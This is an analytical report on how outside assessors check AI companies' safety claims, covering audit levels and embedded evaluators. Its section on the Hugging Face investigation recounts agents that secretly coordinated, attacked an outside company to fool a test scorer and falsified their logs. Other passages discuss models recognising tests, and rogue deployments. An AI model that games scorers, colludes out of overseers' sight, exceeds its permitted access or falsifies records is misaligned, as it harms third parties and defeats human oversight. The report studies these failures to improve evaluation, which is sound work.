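All three ratios assume that extra work does some good, but it can also do harm, which the estimate has to subtract. The obvious danger in assessment is false reassurance. In the earlier example of an outside assessor, a system that passes a brief look still has an 18 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 5 per cent after a thorough check. If a regulator mistakes the brief look for a thorough check and drops a safeguard it would otherwise have kept, the public is worse off than if nobody had assessed the system.

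How much harm this does depends on how people use the assessment, so a founder can reduce the harm by publishing how long the testers had, what they could examine and which risks they didn't cover. The founder may lose some customers by doing this, because a developer might prefer a pass with fewer qualifications.

A new organisation can also do harm by drawing scarce staff away from other work. Suppose it hires ten testers, eight of whom were doing equally useful work for existing evaluators. The field gains the work of only two people, although the new organisation will report ten. The field gains even less if the existing evaluators have to abandon projects halfway.

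Training people from related fields, such as financial auditing or aviation safety, avoids much of this but takes longer. If it delayed the organisation's useful work from month 18 to month 24, and a rival would still have arrived at month 30, the counterfactual share would halve, from 25 to 12.5 per cent. But ten additional testers at half the share would still contribute two and a half times as much as two at the full share, as long as the training made them equally good.

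## How an outsider checks a company's safety claim

The assessor finds out exactly what the company claims and decides what evidence a claim of that type needs. She then compares this with the evidence the company has, looks for what is missing, and publishes a conclusion that includes how sure she is. These steps will be familiar to people from financial auditing or aviation safety. But a financial auditor starts from accounts that follow agreed rules, and AI companies have no such rules for safety claims, so the assessor often has to write the claim herself. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature.

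### Stating the claim

An outsider can check a safety claim only if it names the model, the harm, the people who might cause it and the level of risk. "Our model is safe" is too vague, but a company could claim that "in the next six months, the chance that somebody without expert training uses this model to shut down a hospital's computers is below 1 in 1,000." The assessor should get the company to accept her wording before she tests anything. Otherwise, the company can respond to a bad result by saying it never made that claim.

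METR (2026) stated precisely what it was asking when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions matter because a company that speeds up its research with its own AI might build AI with dangerous abilities before its safety work is ready. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or whether the model was aligned. People who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might well have assumed it had checked both.

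A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but people often cite it to support much broader claims about "reasoning".

Safety claims can likewise go further than the tests behind them. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The correction matters because a weakness in any part can make the whole system fail.

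### Four types of claim

Most safety claims belong to one of four types, and each needs different evidence.

| Type | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "The model can't give a novice useful help with a biological weapon" | Hard tests with good tools and several attempts; human experts' scores on the same tests; a danger mark that the company chose in advance |
| Safeguard | "Our filter stops nearly all such requests" | Attacks on the complete system by skilled people with enough time; records of what got through in real use |
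| Alignment | "The model doesn't work against its developers or users" | Behaviour in settings that the model doesn't recognise as tests; its written reasoning; details of its training; incidents in real use |
| Policy | "We followed our own safety policy" | The version in force at the time; dated records of decisions; interviews with the staff who made them |

An ability claim is the most reassuring kind if it is true, because a model that can't help with a biological weapon needs no filter for requests about one. But ability claims get harder to support as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model passes every test a company has, the company must either build harder tests or rely on its safeguards and the model's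 alignment.

A company can judge a risk correctly but still be wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold in its own policy. In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

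A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached certain danger levels. An assessor who checks a policy claim should therefore say which version of the policy she used and list what the company has since removed from it.

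### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

A company that wants to persuade outsiders may write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The conclusion depends on several smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview has roughly this form. It describes specific ways the model could do serious harm, then gives evidence about how Anthropic monitored the training and whether the model can reason in ways people can't follow, keep secrets, or act carefully and decisively.

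The reviewer can challenge the evidence, the smaller claims, or the step from those claims to the conclusion. METR challenged all three in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examines a report from February 2026.

Anthropic wanted to show that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. From the answers, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and so judged the risk low in all of them.

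METR found the survey far too weak to support this. The lowest answer on offer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0 to just under 50 per cent, which would not justify the description "very low". The survey's title and first sentence also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher tier in its safety policy, which METR thought might encourage them to rule that out.

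Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Some of the five had misread the question or changed their minds, so asking them was reasonable. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the corrections could lower the estimate but hardly raise it. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

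The rest of the argument also had gaps. Anthropic didn't explicitly argue that AI would automate AI research before it automated, say, dangerous work in biology. And AI could be dangerous without fully automating AI research, because progress might become much faster if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing survey answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

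The review drew on months of uneventful public use, which Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model, so it is better evidence that the model was safe than that Anthropic had good reason to think so at the time. The review also took METR two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had written up the risks of Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which the review didn't apply.

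### Tests that are too weak

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and several attempts. Under-elicitation means doing this badly, so that the model looks weaker than it is. This is a serious problem for claims about a model's abilities because a low score is supposed to be reassuring, and careless testing can easily produce one.

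In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined the tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on some AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's test of the newer Sonnet 3.7 gave only 0.24, so better testing raised the score about ten times as much as the newer model did. He also reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods for drawing out a model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

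The number of attempts a model is allowed can matter as much as the tools it is given. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Which of these figures is right depends on the danger. A criminal who can easily see which attempt worked benefits from all ten, unless the first failure raises the alarm.

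Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies didn't explain how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI concluded that the model was just short of its threshold for high risk. It didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind declared Gemini 2.5 Pro free of dangerous abilities in this area but shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

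He admits he picked his examples of poor elicitation for effect, because companies reveal too little for a systematic study. Working from public documents, he could show that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence, but not that it was false. Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, although its tests hadn't shown this. The post includes no reply from the companies, but Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. All these models are now old, and Anthropic has since begun to publish its reasoning in the kind of risk report that METR reviewed.

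An assessor with access to the model can check for under-elicitation by repeating a sample of the company's tests with better tools and more attempts. An assessor without access can ask for full records of the failed runs. A failed run doesn't show that the model lacks the ability if it stopped early or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models were learning to distinguish tests from real use. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this among the report's critical findings. This evaluation awareness mainly threatens alignment claims, because a model trying to deceive its developers would have every reason to behave well in a test.

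In March, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic let METR read the full report, including passages it kept from the public. METR's main worry was that test awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

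Some critics think that alignment tests make models look worse than they are. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that most papers on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, "skip basic scientific rigor". José Orallo, an AI evaluation researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the field was "in disarray" (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). A contrived story can provoke behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use, so the assessor should check an alarming result as carefully as a reassuring one. For example, she can change the details that make the story look artificial and see whether the behaviour changes.

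### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the company has avoided these mistakes, tested its model on 300 realistic tasks and seen no failures. How often might the model still fail?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a single clean run is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 in a row is (1 − p)^300. The assessor looks for the rate at which such a lucky streak would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

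(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

At any failure rate above about 1 per cent, 300 clean runs would be even less likely, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the general rule is very simple:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

Thirty runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate, and 3,000 put it at 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

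If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a 1 per cent bound on the failure rate still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need three million clean runs. This might be feasible if each task took a few seconds and a computer could mark it, but not if each took hours and needed an expert to judge.

Even 1 per cent is too optimistic unless the company chose its tasks at random from real use, the runs were independent and the company noticed every failure. If the 300 runs were ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the task alone determines whether the model fails, the company has only ten independent results and the bound is about 26 per cent. If the marking system detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2 per cent. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the runs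 were informative and the bound is 10 per cent.

Running a test more times won't reveal failures on the kinds of tasks it leaves out. Suppose one in a thousand customer tasks is of a kind the company never tested, and the model fails at half of those. With a million tasks a day, that makes 500 failures a day, and the company could run its test for years without seeing one. The assessor can reduce the problem by comparing the test with records of how customers use the model, but those records don't exist before a release.

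### The Hugging Face investigation

Tests of single agents don't cover the use of agents in large groups. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of its agents in a test of their hacking skills. Each was meant to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

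Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a company could run any number of clean tests on isolated agents without learning that this might happen.

The three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which Redwood Research lists: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of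 a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May.

Their check of OpenAI's records is the most instructive part of their work. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, the logs of what each agent did and thought, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some the investigators already had. They then chose 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communications and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that sent it. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity. An assessor can use this method wherever a company keeps two records of the same events.

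The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running the same model, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones.

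OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had found, and nine of its researchers answered questions. But it could remove non-public information from the report, and it published its own account, which the investigators did not see beforehand. The investigators' report is good evidence of what the agents did during a few days in July, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months.

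### What the company left out

The investigators noticed the missing transcripts because they had another record to check against. An assessor who has only a finished report can instead check it against a list of what it should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does this for chemical and biological tests, comparing companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. Assessors' own reports have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most published evaluations omitted the assessors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

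Sometimes the assessor has seen the evidence but can't share it. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

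Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.

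Outsiders with no access can still compare what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged grades from seven experts. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers companies' plans to keep control of extremely capable AI.

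Some companies' low grades may partly reflect their failure to answer the survey. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, and these were also the four lowest scorers, although Alibaba trailed Z.ai by only 0.01 points. They may be doing less on safety, or just disclosing less of what they do. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, since its customers can build in their own safety controls. It also argued that anyone can scrutinise an open model. That is a fair point about claims of what a model can do, but Mistral could still publish a safety policy, as the institute says it should.

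The panel included several people who were already very worried about advanced AI. The institute keeps panellists' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The Index is most useful for finding out which companies have published a policy, weakened a pledge or explained who can halt a release, all of which a reader can check. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) notes that the Index's scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. OpenAI led the risk assessment category on evidence the institute collected up to 3 June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July.

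### Publishing the conclusion

An assessor who reports only "pass" or "fail" leaves out much of what she has learned. For each important claim in Anthropic's February report, METR gave separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. This let it tell readers that Anthropic was probably right but hadn't shown it. Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey if METR had given it only a "pass".

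An assessor should also state when its conclusion applies and what its limits are. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It limited this conclusion to the four weeks from 16 February, and expected the danger to increase substantially within months.

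Readers also need to know what could have kept a worse finding out of the report. METR discloses that any company could have withdrawn without an announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

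Confidence is easiest to understand as a number. The assessor of the 300 clean runs might write: "We saw no failures in 300 tasks, which we chose at random from last month's customer records. The failure rate on tasks like these is probably below 1 per cent, but that could still mean thousands of failures a day. We did not test groups of agents. In 12 runs, the model's output mentioned being tested, and leaving those runs out raises the 1 per cent bound only slightly. We think the company's claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and one serious failure in the next 300 tasks would lower that to below 50 per cent."

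## Who assesses AI companies now, and how much they are allowed to see

An assessor who has read a company's internal records can support stronger conclusions than one who has only used its chatbot, but both may call their work an independent evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such evaluations. A level indicates how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is, so a very thorough audit could show with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

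### The four assurance levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What she could conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; a few key staff | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the safeguards have no glaring faults | Abilities that only expert testing brings out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
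| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions; internal messages about safety | The company has hidden no major training run or release | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion |
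| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several separate teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares its written policies with what staff say happens, and checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. She still assumes that nobody is deliberately deceiving her, and catching such deception takes AAL-3 or AAL-4. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control, and the paper suggests that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

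Higher levels also cover more of the company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the firm that made it. A company may have a well-guarded public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the audit ends. Systems that are safe individually may be dangerous together, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Even the best filters on a public service can't stop a thief who copies the model from running it without them.

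The authors estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that the higher levels might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

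### Where practice stands

According to Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested models and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

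Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or AVERI, which could all benefit if companies had to accept deeper audits. But METR's staff had no obvious reason to put one of METR's own reviews on the lowest step, so that placement is probably fair.

In some older industries, an AAL-1 check wouldn't count as an audit. Aircraft makers need approval for their designs before they sell them, and have to report incidents. Under established financial auditing standards, a company that withholds evidence without good reason can expect its auditor to count that against it. These industries have still had disasters, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the regulator had left too much of the checking to the manufacturer. Finance also has an "expectations gap", where the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud and auditors promise much less. AI assessment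 could easily develop the same problem, since most people who hear that outsiders "audited" a model won't ask at which level.

METR's recent work at Anthropic went further than anything the January paper described. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August risk report.

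METR's work looks like an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it mostly examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A full AAL-2 audit would also look at safeguards, past incidents and how the company decides what to release. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public got less assurance from the work than METR did.

### The assessors and their capacity

The table lists the main organisations that check frontier developers, with the deepest access each is known to have had or agreed.

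| Assessor | What it checks | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do alone, how far AI speeds up AI research, misaligned behaviour, monitoring | Employee-like access at Anthropic; records of one very large training run at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people inside OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | Deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks; incidents | Six weeks inside OpenAI |
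| Redwood Research | Control of systems that may not be trustworthy | OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Dangerous abilities before release | Early access to models, and sometimes their written reasoning and internal documents |
| SecureBio | Help with chemical and biological weapons | One chapter of Anthropic's risk report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Abilities, resistance to attack, whether models behave as intended | An early arrangement with Anthropic |
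| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI |

Other for-profit testers, such as Vals AI, which ranks models on tasks from law and finance, can do much of their work as ordinary customers. AVERI isn't in the table because it works on audit standards and doesn't carry out audits.

In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AVERI's launch plan was $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would fund the 31 staff that McAleese counted at METR in 2025 for nearly five years. The money may not last that long, because METR is hiring and tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power.

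Money probably does not limit outside assessment at present. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, auditing all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index once a year would cost $9 million, about an eighth of what METR raised in half a year. Even at three times that price, the commitments to METR alone would cover more than two years of audits.

Staff time is harder to find. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic used about half a person-year, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will use two person-years. If each of the four types of claim (ability, safeguard, alignment and policy) takes between half a person-year and two person-years to check at each company, one round of checks at nine companies would take 18 to 72 person-years. Parts of it would soon be out of date because companies release new models so often. METR could just about manage 18 person-years if it dropped much of its other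 research.

Developers are much larger than the organisations that assess them. METR's team inside Anthropic and Apollo's inside OpenAI have six people each, while Glass.ai counted hundreds of safety staff at the leading companies. Assessors don't need that many people, because they check a sample of the work rather than repeat all of it. METR learned a good deal at Anthropic with two or three people. But such a small team can't look at everything, and what it leaves out depends heavily on the scope it agrees with the company.

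Assessors with more access also have more secrets to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask how well a small non-profit would protect their unreleased models and training records from a determined spy.

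### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

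Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared it would leak trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have given up some of that control during the talks.

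Other assessors get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the first, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once it finishes its current review. Until then, a SecureBio report on Anthropic is weaker evidence than a METR report, even if the scientists are equally good, because Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a report it didn't like.

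Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work behind METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, ETV Bharat reported. The embedded team's own reports will show how well the new terms work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer, and a dispute about contact with outside assessors came first. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

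Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

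OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to them.

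The two accounts partly agree. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said the dismissals were about confidential information that the researchers had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. So contact with outsiders was very probably part of the stated case against at least some of the three. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether that contact broke any rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't settle either question.

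The dismissals could weaken outside assessment even if OpenAI is right. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's researchers to answer their questions. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR has good reason to say less, particularly if nobody has explained what is allowed. The three researchers said in their letter that this was already happening.

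Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use.

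Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed plan. Under it, six people will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during use inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but under the terms it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

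METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the two have only preliminarily agreed on a second project, in which METR would test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

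Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans to disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

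Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as an independent check on what OpenAI says about them.

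Critics say the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff talk to one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo talks to. OpenAI must also be involved before the assessors have a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

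OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. After the October dismissals, one advantage of a list is that the people on it know they have permission to talk. But an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence is unlikely to be on it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee's tip could therefore lead Apollo to the right log file, but if OpenAI kept no record, the public might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

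Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which brings credible assessors to important questions, but thinks it doesn't fulfil the promise of employee-level access. His judgement seems about right. On the paper's scale, Transluce's six weeks are close to AAL-1. Apollo's project has the length and some of the technical access of AAL-2, but Apollo doesn't have free access to staff.

### Levels, claims and companies that nobody covers

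Nobody has reached AAL-3 at any company. METR comes closest at Anthropic, but Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR, and an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision. No outsider can yet confirm that a developer has disclosed all its large training runs, so every current finding depends on the assumption that the company isn't hiding a model.

Assessors of OpenAI now focus mostly on alignment. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety policy when it released a model, or how well it protects its models from theft. METR has examined whether Anthropic's models crossed a threshold in the company's policy, but that is only part of checking how the company makes its decisions. Assessment of incidents is also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November,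 alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR and Redwood's investigation covered one of them.

The embedded teams announced by the end of November all appear to be at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta let METR test their internal models early in the year. In September, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the same voluntary pledge as Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign it, and no independent assessor is known to have continuing access inside any of them. Outsiders can download and test the models these companies publish, but they can't see how the companies trained those models, what they found in their own tests, or which models they haven't published.

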